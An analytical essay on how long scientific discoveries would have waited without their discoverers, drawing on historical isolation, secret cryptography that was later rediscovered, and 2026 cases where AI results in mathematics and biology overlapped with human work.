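If every scientific community were about to make the same discoveries, losing touch with the others would do it little harm. The First World War provides a test of this. Foreign journals arrived late, organisers cancelled international conferences, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their colleagues from Germany and its allies. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. The share of citations that went to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%. Citations to the enemy's prewar research did not fall in the same way, which suggests that scientists didn't know about the new work, and weren't merely refusing to cite it. The titles of papers from the two camps also became less alike.

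Iaria and colleagues then compared scientists who had relied on the best research from abroad with those who had relied on research from home. American biochemists, in the first group, published about 30% fewer papers a year after 1914 relative to American biologists, in the second. Scientists who had depended on the enemy camp's best work also produced less Nobel-nominated research and introduced fewer new scientific words, such as "isotope" and "hormone". Output fell furthest among the most productive scientists.

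So these scientists could not quickly replace what they would have read in foreign journals. A field that works at 70% of its former speed for ten years ends up three years behind, if the number of papers is a fair measure of progress. That delay comes from losing a whole stream of results, and losing any single one would presumably have caused a shorter delay. The war disrupted science in other ways too, but the findings hold when Iaria and colleagues allow for changes that affected each field within each camp, and when they leave out chemists, who did the most weapons research.

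The separation of Soviet and Western mathematics lasted much longer, from 1922 to 1992, though it was never complete. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran describe how Soviet authorities opened foreign letters and required special permission to publish abroad. In 1936 a political campaign accused the mathematician Nikolai Luzin of saving his main results for foreign journals, and afterwards his colleagues published almost entirely in Russian and at home.

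By the 1980s, Soviet and American mathematicians had very different specialities. Americans published about three times as many papers overall, but Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, and only 0.06 in statistics. This was partly because the Soviet Union spent less on computers, and because statistics was politically dangerous there. But Borjas and Doran trace much of the difference to a few individuals. Andrey Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold built up fields in Moscow that remained small in America. John Milnor and Raoul Bott did the same for the topology of manifolds in America, and Soviet mathematicians never replicated the body of work that followed.

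After the Soviet Union collapsed, the share of American mathematicians' citations that went to old Soviet papers rose 40% above its earlier trend. This suggests that the papers contained results Americans had not found for themselves, like the Soviet work that helped Diaconis with his twenty-year-old problem. The evidence isn't conclusive, because more than 300 Soviet mathematicians had moved to the United States and could draw attention to papers that Americans would otherwise have ignored.

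Soviet and American scientists' different specialities are also weaker evidence of long lead times than they first appear. American organisations had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, so an American who knew that a subject was thriving in Moscow had a reason to work on something else. Sometimes both countries did find the same thing. Soviet rockets detected a radiation belt around the Earth in 1959, and English translations reported it in 1960 and 1961. In January 1962 NASA announced that its satellite Explorer XII, launched the previous August, had discovered the belt. Once both countries could send instruments into space, the second discovery came about two years after the first.

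Much older separations could last far longer. Greek philosophers were describing a spherical Earth by the fourth century BC, but Chinese scholars still did not hold this view when Jesuit missionaries brought it to them in the sixteenth century. Some participants in the LessWrong discussion find this hard to believe, since sailors can see the top of an island before its beach. Others reply that no Chinese record or map from those two thousand years contains the idea. Another participant points out that almost every other civilisation that might have discovered it could have learned it from the Greeks. Two cases are too few to tell whether the Greeks were unusually quick or the Chinese unusually slow.

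### Secrets that others found again

Like Cavendish's unpublished results, secret discoveries provide better evidence about individual lead times, and cryptography has the best-documented cases.

Until the 1970s, cryptographers believed that two people could exchange secret messages only if they already shared a secret, such as a key. By the 1960s, distributing keys had become a problem for the armed forces, and James Ellis worked on it at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that the need for a shared secret seemed obvious to everyone, including him, so there was no incentive to look for a way around it.

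Ellis changed his mind after reading an October 1944 Bell Telephone report. It proposed that the receiver of a telephone call add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver could subtract the noise they had added. The scheme was impractical, but it worked without a shared secret because the receiver took part in the encryption. Ellis wondered whether the same was possible with written messages, and one night in bed he proved within minutes that it was.

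Ellis's proof used imaginary tables of numbers. The receiver picks a random number as a private key, looks it up in one table, and sends the result to the sender. The sender uses that result and a second table to encrypt the message. The receiver then decrypts it with a third table and the private key. Everybody, including an eavesdropper, can have all three tables, but if they are large and random enough, nobody can work backwards to the private key. Ellis wrote this up in January 1970. He knew too little number theory to find a practical version, but his colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. In Cocks's version, the receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and sends out the product. Anyone can encrypt a message with the product, but decrypting it requires the two primes, which are extremely hard to recover from the product.

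Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976. In April 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described the system now called RSA, of which Cocks's method is a special case. GCHQ began releasing its papers twenty years later, in December 1997. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, Diffie accepted that the two inventions were parallel.

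The other case concerns the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, a cipher that IBM designed and the US government adopted in 1977. DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds and mixes in parts of a secret key in each round. Differential cryptanalysis attacks such ciphers by encrypting pairs of messages that differ in a known way. Because DES mixes the same key into both messages, the key cancels out when the attacker compares them. Some differences are more likely than others to survive each round, so an attacker who tries enough pairs can find some that followed the likely pattern and use them to work out parts of the key.

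Biham and Shamir (1990), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, used this method to break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. The full cipher was much harder to break. Coppersmith (1994), one of its designers, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the IBM team had known the method by 1974 and had built DES to resist it. After discussions with the US National Security Agency, the team kept the method secret because it could break many other ciphers.

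| Discovery | In secret | In public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | January 1970 | June 1976 | About 6 years |
| A practical system based on large primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | About 3 years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Written up August 1976, conceived earlier | November 1976 | At least 3 months |
| Encryption based on the knapsack problem | Not found at GCHQ | October 1977 | None |
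| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1988–1990 | About 14–16 years |

Once researchers outside GCHQ had the basic idea of encryption without a shared secret, they found a working method faster than GCHQ had. RSA came ten months after Diffie and Hellman's conference paper, while Cocks's method came almost four years after Ellis's proof. More people could work on a published problem, and some of them knew the right mathematics.

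Differential cryptanalysis followed the same pattern as the maser. Nobody published the method for about fourteen years, and then several people came close to it at almost the same time. Coppersmith notes that in 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to attack FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT, and that Eli Biham and Shamir began their work that year. He adds that Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, shortly before they did. Although IBM was well over a decade ahead, the public would have waited hardly any longer without Biham and Shamir.

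These gaps may not be typical. We know about these secrets because somebody eventually disclosed them, and at IBM the disclosure followed the public rediscovery. A secret that nobody has rediscovered is more likely to remain secret, so the sample probably leaves out some of the longest leads. But academic cryptography was a very small field in the early 1970s, and a larger field might have found the same results sooner.

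### Discoveries with no known rival

The LessWrong discussion began as an attempt to list discoveries that nobody else was close to making. John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment theory, opened it with four tentative candidates, including Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948. Shannon showed that a noisy communication channel has a definite capacity, and that suitable codes can send messages at any rate below it with as few errors as one likes. Wentworth argued that the closest earlier work, by Harry Nyquist, was twenty years old and had none of the core ideas, and that nobody had come much closer since. Another participant added that Shannon opened and largely completed a field by himself, which usually takes five to ten people between five and twenty years.

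A sceptic replies that scientists accepted Shannon's theory quickly, which may mean the field was ready for it, and that any close rivals would have abandoned their work when they read his. Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics*, also published in 1948, gives this some support, because it measured information in much the same way. But the theory's surprising result was that noise limits the speed of reliable communication and not its accuracy, and engineers had little reason to look for a theorem that contradicted what they took for granted. Without Shannon, others would probably have found the measure within a year or so but taken much longer to find the theorem.

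The participants also disagree about general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. One removed it from a list of candidates because it had several discoverers. David Hilbert reached essentially the same equations as Einstein in late 1915. But another participant argues that only Hilbert and Gunnar Nordström came close, and that they did so because Einstein's unfinished work had influenced them. Hilbert had heard Einstein lecture on the theory that summer, so his result is poor evidence of what would have happened without Einstein.

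The theory also used geometry that few physicists knew, and experiments gave them little reason to look for it. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, and for more than fifty years nobody had explained why. By the 1960s, physicists including Richard Feynman had derived Einstein's equations from quantum theory. Although they knew what answer to aim for, their work suggests that the wait would have been a few decades, not centuries. Special relativity, another of Wentworth's candidates, is much less convincing, because Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had most of the mathematics. Einstein himself later judged that it had been ripe for discovery in 1905.

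Several other candidates for a long wait fail given what other researchers were doing at the time. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in 1911, three years after he first liquefied helium, and others were already studying how cold affects a metal's electrical resistance. When two engineers at Bell Labs detected the faint radiation left over from the early universe, a group at Princeton was preparing to search for it. Lorenz noticed chaos in 1961 while running weather simulations, when few scientists used computers. One participant argues that someone else would have noticed it as computers spread.

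This should make us cautious about the remaining candidates. Most of the people who proposed them were not historians of the subject, and some took their examples from AI models. A discovery can also seem to have no rivals merely because nobody has searched for them. One participant suggests that a more convincing example would be a lost result that experts recognised as a major advance when somebody found it decades later. Galois's work comes fairly close.

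### What would have shortened the wait

Scientists could not have discovered superconductivity before there was liquid helium, or the radiation belt before there were rockets, however hard they thought. Such discoveries had to wait a long time for the instrument, but the lead time was short because several groups usually acquired it at about the same time. The lead time is longer when only one person can make the instrument. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek discovered microorganisms in the seventeenth century with lenses he made by a secret method, and other lensmakers took decades to catch up.

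Even when a discovery needs an instrument, though, the data may be available long before anyone understands them. In 1941 the astronomer Andrew McKellar measured a temperature of about two degrees above absolute zero for molecules in space. This was an effect of the radiation that the Bell Labs engineers detected more than twenty years later. Anyone who had connected McKellar's result with a theory of the early universe could have predicted that radiation.

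Other discoveries had to wait for demand. A general who sends a few dispatches by courier has little use for encryption without a shared key, and Cocks's method is useless without a machine that can multiply very large numbers. IBM began the work that led to DES because a bank wanted to protect messages to its cash machines. With more thought, people in 1900 might have worked out the mathematics behind these systems, much of which was already long known, but nobody would have had a reason to use it.

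The clearest cases in which only thought was missing are Mendel's laws, Galois's theory, and differential cryptanalysis after 1977, when the full description of DES was public and anyone with a computer could study it. Ellis's idea is another such case, at least from the 1960s, when the armed forces badly wanted a solution. The report that gave him the clue had existed since 1944. But GCHQ already employed plenty of capable cryptographers, and they thought there was no solution, so they weren't looking for one. Ten times as many cryptographers with the same belief might have ignored the problem for almost as long.

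## The case that AI mainly brings forward what was coming

A large supply of automated researchers could turn out like GCHQ's cryptographers, with many capable people or systems that have learned the same things and overlook the same possibilities. If so, the automated researchers would mostly make discoveries that people were about to make anyway.

Language models learn mainly from published writing, which human researchers can read too, so if a model can work out a result from the literature, somebody else could have. The journalist 张 (2026) reports in *AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验* that Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Resolution, thinks accumulated human knowledge is enough for AI agents to keep making discoveries without seeing anyone's private data, so scientists may repeatedly find that AI has beaten them to an answer. Zhang Zheng, a professor at the University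 of Hong Kong, argues in 虎嗅's *AI让科研变成“科学自动机”，副作用是什么？* (2026) that automated systems search only within what people have already written, so they quickly fill gaps in existing research but can't come up with concepts from outside it.

People also choose most of the questions that AI works on. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it to suggest directions, but when developing a specific research question, they usually supplied the question and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. If a scientist can put a question to an AI, people have already thought of it, and in cases like Mendel's, thinking of the question was the hard part.

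Many scientists also put their questions to the same few models. In *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*, the cryptographer Prabhanjan Ananth told Hall that when someone mentions an open problem now, "the first thing is to see if GPT solves it".

The argument is convincing for ordinary questions that many specialists could answer if they had the time. It is weaker for results that can follow from the literature for decades before anyone notices. People can also choose problems that have defeated everyone else, and AI has solved some famous ones.

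### What copies of one model are worth

A company can run thousands of copies of a model, but they don't search independently. They share the same training, so they tend to try the same approaches and fail on the same problems.

A formula from survey statistics illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose *N* measurements each have variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)/*N*. The average of *n* independent measurements has variance σ²/*n*. The two are equal when

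*n* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

We can treat each copy's attempt at a problem as a measurement, with ρ as the correlation between attempts. This correlation is 0 when the attempts are independent and 1 when the copies always succeed or fail together. At ρ = 0.01, 1,000 copies are equivalent to 1,000/10.99, or about 91, independent copies.

| Correlation between copies (ρ) | 100 copies are worth | 1,000 copies are worth | 1,000,000 copies are worth |
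|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 91 | 500 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured ρ for research. The formula can also underestimate the benefit of searching, because it describes averages and a discovery needs only one success.

Suppose instead that a copy solves 1% of problems on average, but has a better chance with some problems than with others. Suppose also that those chances follow a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and that the correlation between two copies' results on the same problem is about 0.01. A thousand copies would then all fail on 9% of problems. A thousand independent researchers, each with a 1% chance on every problem, would all fail on only 0.004%, and about 240 of them would do as well as the thousand copies. Ten thousand copies would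 all fail on 1%. Extra copies keep helping, but slowly, and the problems they leave unsolved are the ones that suit that model worst.

Human researchers' ideas are correlated too. Gell-Mann and Zweig, for example, separately proposed quarks in the same year. The important questions are whether copies of a model are more alike than people are, and whether they miss the same things people miss.

### How alike AI ideas are

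Experiments suggest that ideas from AI are much more alike than ideas from people. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2025), Chenglei Si and colleagues had a Claude model generate 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics, and only about 200 per topic were distinct. Expert reviewers nevertheless rated the AI's ideas as more novel, on average, than those of human researchers, so a model can produce original ideas and still repeat itself often. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a similar result from a 2025 study of 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each extra human essay added more new ideas than each extra essay by GPT-4.

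Using models from different companies may not make ideas much more varied. *IDEAFix* (2026) compared several companies' models on design tasks and found that their ideas were similar and leaned strongly towards digital technology, even when the prompts encouraged novelty. Research ideas might vary more than design ideas.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) is a closer test. It reconstructed the related work that came before each of a set of real papers, then had models propose an idea from the same starting point. The models' ideas covered a much narrower range of types than those in the real papers, and most combined or synthesised existing work. This held across model families and scientific fields.

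AI ideas can resemble one another without resembling ours. A thousand copies of a model could all have the same idea, and it could be one that no person would have had for fifty years. The AI ideas did concentrate on combining existing work, which gives the argument some support, because other people who read the same papers could combine them too. But the comparison was between types of idea, so it doesn't show how soon anyone else would have had a particular one.

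The similarity may also be partly fixable. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reviews earlier studies, which most consistently attribute the similarity to post-training, the stage in which developers train a model to respond the way they want. Users can also make copies differ. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) built a system in which an AI agent chooses its own question. Over 13 development runs, the agent's questions shifted a great deal when Fujimura changed the one or two sentences that set the research area. A company could therefore give each of a thousand copies different instructions. If people write those instructions, though, much of the variety still comes from people.

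Letting agents work together for longer has not yet produced many new ideas. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. The agents shared a preprint server, reviewed each other's work and wrote 936 studies. They checked results well when they ran the code, but they contributed few new ideas. People had set their topics, and about two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

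AI may also be narrowing what human scientists study. In *Nature*, Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI use was associated with a nearly 5% narrower range of topics. That reduction is modest, and much of the AI was older machine learning rather than chatbots. The research integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik worries that chatbots will have the same effect if scientists use them to come up with ideas, according to 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*. If scientists do crowd into popular topics, lead times there will get shorter and fewer people will look for discoveries elsewhere.

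### Four overlaps in 2026

In July 2026, two groups used the same model to solve the same problem in unclonable encryption, a branch of quantum cryptography. Unclonable encryption encodes a message in a quantum state so that an attacker can't split it into two parts that both reveal the message once the key is known. If the message is a single bit, two receivers can agree on a guess and both be right half the time, so the aim is to keep their chance as close to 50% as possible. Anne Broadbent and Sébastien Lord set out the modern version of the problem in 2019, but later schemes were inefficient, had only weak security or relied on extra assumptions.

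In the new scheme, the message is hidden in a combination of measurements on *n* quantum bits, and the key specifies which measurements to make. Ragavan (2026), in *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates*, proved that the chance of both receivers succeeding is at most

½ + ½√(2ⁿ / (4ⁿ − 1)),

which is about 50.05% for twenty quantum bits. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found the proof in the sixth round of work, after Ragavan had pushed it to look for simpler methods.

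Ananth and Amit Sahai submitted a paper on the same day as Ragavan, three hours apart, with a construction and proof that Ragavan calls "essentially identical". They had used the same model, through a system built at the University of California, Los Angeles. Hall explains that Ragavan and Sahai had both heard the question earlier that month in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley.

So if Ragavan had never worked on the problem, the proof would have appeared at practically the same time. But this is poor evidence of how much later it would have appeared without the model, because both groups used it. Other researchers' progress is more informative. Botteron, Designolle and Fawzi, who wrote *Pauli Encodings & Unclonable Encryption* (2026), had been working on the same family of schemes in Lyon since May, with some help from weaker AI models. They had studied the scheme that Ragavan proved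 secure but had only partial results for it. In *Statistically secure uncloneable encryption of arbitrary messages*, Bhattacharyya, Broadbent and Culf (2026) extended the new result to longer messages before the end of July, without using AI.

People were clearly close, but they might not have finished quickly. Ragavan had tried the problem a couple of years earlier and failed. The two groups later merged their work, and *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai, 2026) explains why the two main existing techniques appear insufficient. The Lyon team was using one of them. The lead time was probably between a few months and a few years.

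In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes the company's statement that its scientists had given "only high-level direction". MITテクノロジーレビュー's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports that after 21 hours the agents had identified a pattern of repeated DNA around an already known enzyme. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

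Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a doctoral student at the University of Copenhagen, replied that he and his colleagues had been studying related enzymes since 2022 and had already found the repeats. They had also shared unpublished material with Claude, though Mestre has no proof that Anthropic used it. According to 张, Anthropic said it had not known of any work describing the same finding and had not trained Claude on users' conversations. It added that Claude's contribution was recognising that the enzymes belonged to a larger system.

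If Anthropic is right, the agents and the Copenhagen team discovered the repeats independently, and the agents made them public sooner only by the time the team would have taken to publish. If the team's material did influence Claude, the case is not evidence of independent discovery. The agents may have a longer lead only on the connection between the repeats and a larger system. Nobody yet knows what that system does, and one biologist objected that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part.

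By October, AI had also overtaken mathematicians on problems they had worked on for years. Dor Minzer of MIT had spent seven years on questions related to the Unique Games Conjecture, Subhash Khot's 2002 conjecture about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Minzer and two graduate students had recently proved a related statement, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture, and were still writing it up. 虎嗅's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that Minzer heard on 11 September that OpenAI might soon announce a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The team posted its 95-page paper three days later. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which covered the Unique Games Conjecture and included a stronger result than the team's.

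AI didn't bring the 4-to-1 result forward, since people had already proved it. It may have brought the result on the Unique Games Conjecture forward by much longer, because Minzer's team had reached only a weaker statement after years of work.

The same difference appears in a dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on a famous problem about them for a year. On 7 September, Buckmaster announced their progress, including a solution to a simplified version. The next day, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the problem. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026) reports that Buckmaster asked whether the pair's extensive use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could have contributed to OpenAI's result. OpenAI replied that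 its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's results before they were public. So people were close to part of the answer, but it is unclear how soon they would have reached the rest.

These cases probably make AI's lead times look shorter than they usually are. They became news because a human team had done similar work, and nobody would have complained about a discovery that no one else was close to making. Merton's list had the same problem, since it counted multiples but not other discoveries. A fairer test would count how many of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts contain something that other people had already found or were about to find.

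### Fifty years of progress in five

Even if AI only brings forward discoveries that somebody would eventually have made, the benefits could be enormous. If a treatment that prevents 100,000 deaths a year came twenty years sooner, it would prevent two million more deaths. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicts a "compressed 21st century", in which AI lets biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. At that pace, a discovery due in fifty years would come in five. There would then be little practical difference between bringing a discovery forward and making one that people would not have made for a long time.

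Scientists who use AI expect much less. In the survey that 许 describes, OpenAI asked 251 scientists about AI's effect on their research, and about half estimated that some discoveries would come three to six years sooner. All 251 had signed up for a programme that offers free access to AI, so even these estimates may be optimistic.

The biologist Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, argues that thinking is not what takes the time in biomedical research. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award. Recruiting patients for a study can take years, breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and some of the mice then have to grow old before they show signs of disease. Amdahl's law describes how such waits limit progress. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole project becomes

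1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. If reading papers and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, doing them a hundred times as fast makes the project only 1.05 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to speed up at least 90% of the work, even if it did that part instantly.

Some of the remaining delays come from how people organise research and could be shortened. Blekhman's own example is Capable, a startup that announced a laboratory able to go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. It built its own animal facility, got approval for its procedures in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. This required money and planning more than better AI, but a company or government that expected AI to supply many promising drugs would have good reason to pay for such a laboratory.

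Other delays come from what researchers are measuring. To learn whether a treatment keeps patients alive for five years, they have to wait five years. Amodei has argued that clinical trials are slow largely because so many drugs barely work, and this is partly right. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients, because the number needed falls roughly with the square of the effect. That makes recruitment faster, but researchers still have to follow the patients for five years. They can sometimes rely on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, but only after someone has shown that it predicts survival.

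Researchers can also get results faster by running experiments side by side, but not when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. Suppose fifty years of biology include a chain of ten discoveries, each needing a two-year experiment before anyone knows what to try next. However quickly AI designs the experiments, the chain will take at least twenty years unless AI can predict some results well enough to skip the experiments that would produce them. Amodei's prediction therefore depends heavily on how many such chains there are and how many of their experiments AI can skip.

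The limits vary widely between fields. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that researchers in mathematics can check a candidate solution almost immediately and at negligible cost, while each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT likewise found that AI helped researchers less in the laboratory than elsewhere. We should therefore expect AI to bring mathematical discoveries forward by much more than medical ones, at least at first. AI research probably falls in between, because its experiments run on computers but can require a lot of computing power.

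## The case that AI reaches what people would not have found

In the 2026 cases where AI and human findings overlapped, people were already working on similar problems. But scientists mostly stay close to their own training and to each other's work, because that is where they can find advice, referees and jobs. Ideas that join distant fields, methods that have gone out of fashion and arguments too long for anyone to check may therefore stay unexplored for decades. An AI system trained on the literature of every field could reach some of them long before people would.

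Suppose science has 200 specialities and 10,000 researchers, who each know their own speciality and one other at random. There are 19,900 pairs of specialities, so an average of about 0.5 researchers know both specialities in a pair, and by the Poisson formula about 60% of pairs have nobody who knows both. The gaps are larger for ideas that need three specialities, since there are 1.3 million combinations of three. These numbers are invented, and they probably understate the gaps, because a researcher's second speciality is usually close to the first. The maser required knowledge from both sides of such a gap, which physicists gained when radar work brought them into microwave engineering.

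### Ideas between fields

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, which makes blood vessels in the fingers close up in the cold. His paper, *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, connected two groups of papers that hardly cited each other and that nobody had put together. One group reported that patients often had thick blood, sticky platelets and vessels that constricted too easily. The other reported that fish oil thins the blood, makes platelets less sticky and relaxes the vessels. A small controlled trial in 1989 found that fish oil delayed attacks in patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease.

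Published papers can therefore jointly imply something that none of their authors has noticed. But without Swanson, a specialist in circulation could easily have made the same connection within the next ten years. Fish oil became a popular research subject only in the 1970s, after Danish researchers linked the diet of Greenland's Inuit to their low rate of heart attacks, so the two halves of the idea had been in print together for perhaps ten years when Swanson connected them.

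In *Accelerating Science with Human-Aware Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Jamshid Sourati and James Evans searched for ideas that people would take a long time to reach on their own. They built a network linking scientists to the materials and properties in their papers. If a few steps through shared authors connect a material to a property, some scientist is well placed to think of the two together. Adding this information improved predictions of future discoveries by up to 400% over methods that used only the content of papers. Sourati and Evans then searched for pairs that looked plausible from the literature but that scientists were unlikely to connect. Theoretical calculations suggested that many of these "alien" hypotheses were promising.

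A promising calculation still needs a lot of work before it becomes a discovery. The method could propose that a material had a property, but it couldn't explain why or design a test. Language models can now do both, so the bottleneck is now checking their proposals. Mathematics is the best field for seeing whether AI finds things that people would have missed, because a computer can check a proof.

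### Thirty years of mathematics in six months

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved in each period. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 fell in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, AI systems or people working with them resolved 88 problems in 2026 and people alone resolved seven, according to Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026).

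Fewer than 32 problems were solved in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, so at that pace the 32 results would have taken more than 34 years. Techno | Phil | oSoph gives a lower figure from the same analysis, about 25 years of progress in six months. That is still fifty times the old pace, while Amodei's "compressed century" requires only a tenfold speedup.

Both figures assume that people would have continued at the old pace. They might have gone faster, since there are more mathematicians than in 1992 and they have better tools, or slower, since everyone who had tried the problems still open in 2026 had failed. Counting problems also gives the Riemann hypothesis the same weight as the hundredth problem on the list.

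Thirty-four years' worth of results may have come, on average, much less or much more than 34 years early, depending on which problems people would have solved next. Suppose AI solved exactly the 32 problems that people would have solved next. People would have solved the first about a year later and the last 34 years later, for an average lead time of 17.5 years. Suppose instead that people were equally likely to solve any of the 100. Each problem would then have had at most a 0.94% chance of being solved each year, and the average wait would have been at least 106 years.

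| Which problems AI solved | Average lead time | Still open after 50 years without AI |
|---|---|---|
| The 32 that people would have solved next | 17.5 years | None |
| Problems three times as likely as the rest to fall to people | 58 years | 42% |
| Problems no more likely than the rest to fall to people | 106 years | 62% |

The middle row is probably closest, though the factor of three is a guess. Some of the problems were clearly within people's reach. For example, Minzer's team had proved a weaker relative of the Unique Games Conjecture just before OpenAI released its results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release contained results on 372 of about 4,000 problems that the company had given its model, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000 each. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. It produced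 no results on more than nine in ten of the problems it was given, and the ones it got results on in a few hours were probably easier than average for people too.

But problems that are easy for AI can be very hard for people. Herbst (2026) recounts in *167 Years, Then a Week* that Anthropic released a proof in November that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP, and that OpenAI released its own proof hours later. People had been unable to settle the question since the late 1970s. Unless one company had learned something of the other's approach, two separate AI efforts finished within a day of each other. This suggests that the order of difficulty of problems is rather different for AI than for people, and it favours the lower rows of the table.

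Herbst also calculates that the problems AI has solved, or is claimed to have solved, in nineteen months had been open for a combined 26,000 years. The time a problem has been open can be far longer than the lead time, because people may have lacked the mathematics needed to solve it for much of that period.

Extrapolating from a slow period can mislead just as badly. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter of the zeta function lie on a single line. These zeros determine how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Mathematicians had gained less than one percentage point since 1989. At that rate, the extra 25.6 points would have taken over 900 years. That estimate is hard to believe, because progress on such questions tends to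 come in jumps.

### New ideas, or known ones at greater length

If AI succeeded mainly by trying more cases than people had patience for, most of its results should be counterexamples, because a single exception disproves a general claim. In July 2026, for instance, Alpöge and Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a claim from 1939 about when a map made of polynomials has an inverse also made of polynomials. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg, who thought the result mostly showed that there are "a lot of polynomials". Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Fortune (2026) that one can check the answer but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

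However, counterexamples are a minority of AI's results. djbinder found that they made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%.

The search for elliptic curves of high rank is the clearest case of a known method applied with more effort. An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, and its rank is roughly the number of independent solutions in fractions needed to generate all the others. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record reached 29 in 2024. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* reports that Claude then beat that record in days. By November 2026 the record was 32, and Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026)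 traces the technique to Elkies's work in 2006. People had known the method for twenty years and could have found these curves with enough work.

OpenAI's results are harder to classify. In August 2026, the company announced ten from its model Astra. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), they ranged from combinatorics and group theory to cryptography and the complexity of quantum computation. This breadth is little evidence that any single proof was original, even though hardly any mathematician could work at the frontier of all these fields. The October release is more informative because mathematicians have commented on individual methods.

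Roman Sauer, for example, liked to replace a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. He had used this trick in a paper on curvature with Sabine Braun. OpenAI's model used the trick and the paper to solve two problems that, in Sauer's words, "could not be farther apart". In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer calls the solutions "deeply creative". The idea was already in print, but only a few people knew it well, and they would have had to look at both problems. Swanson exploited the same kind of gap, but in mathematics a computer can check the answer.

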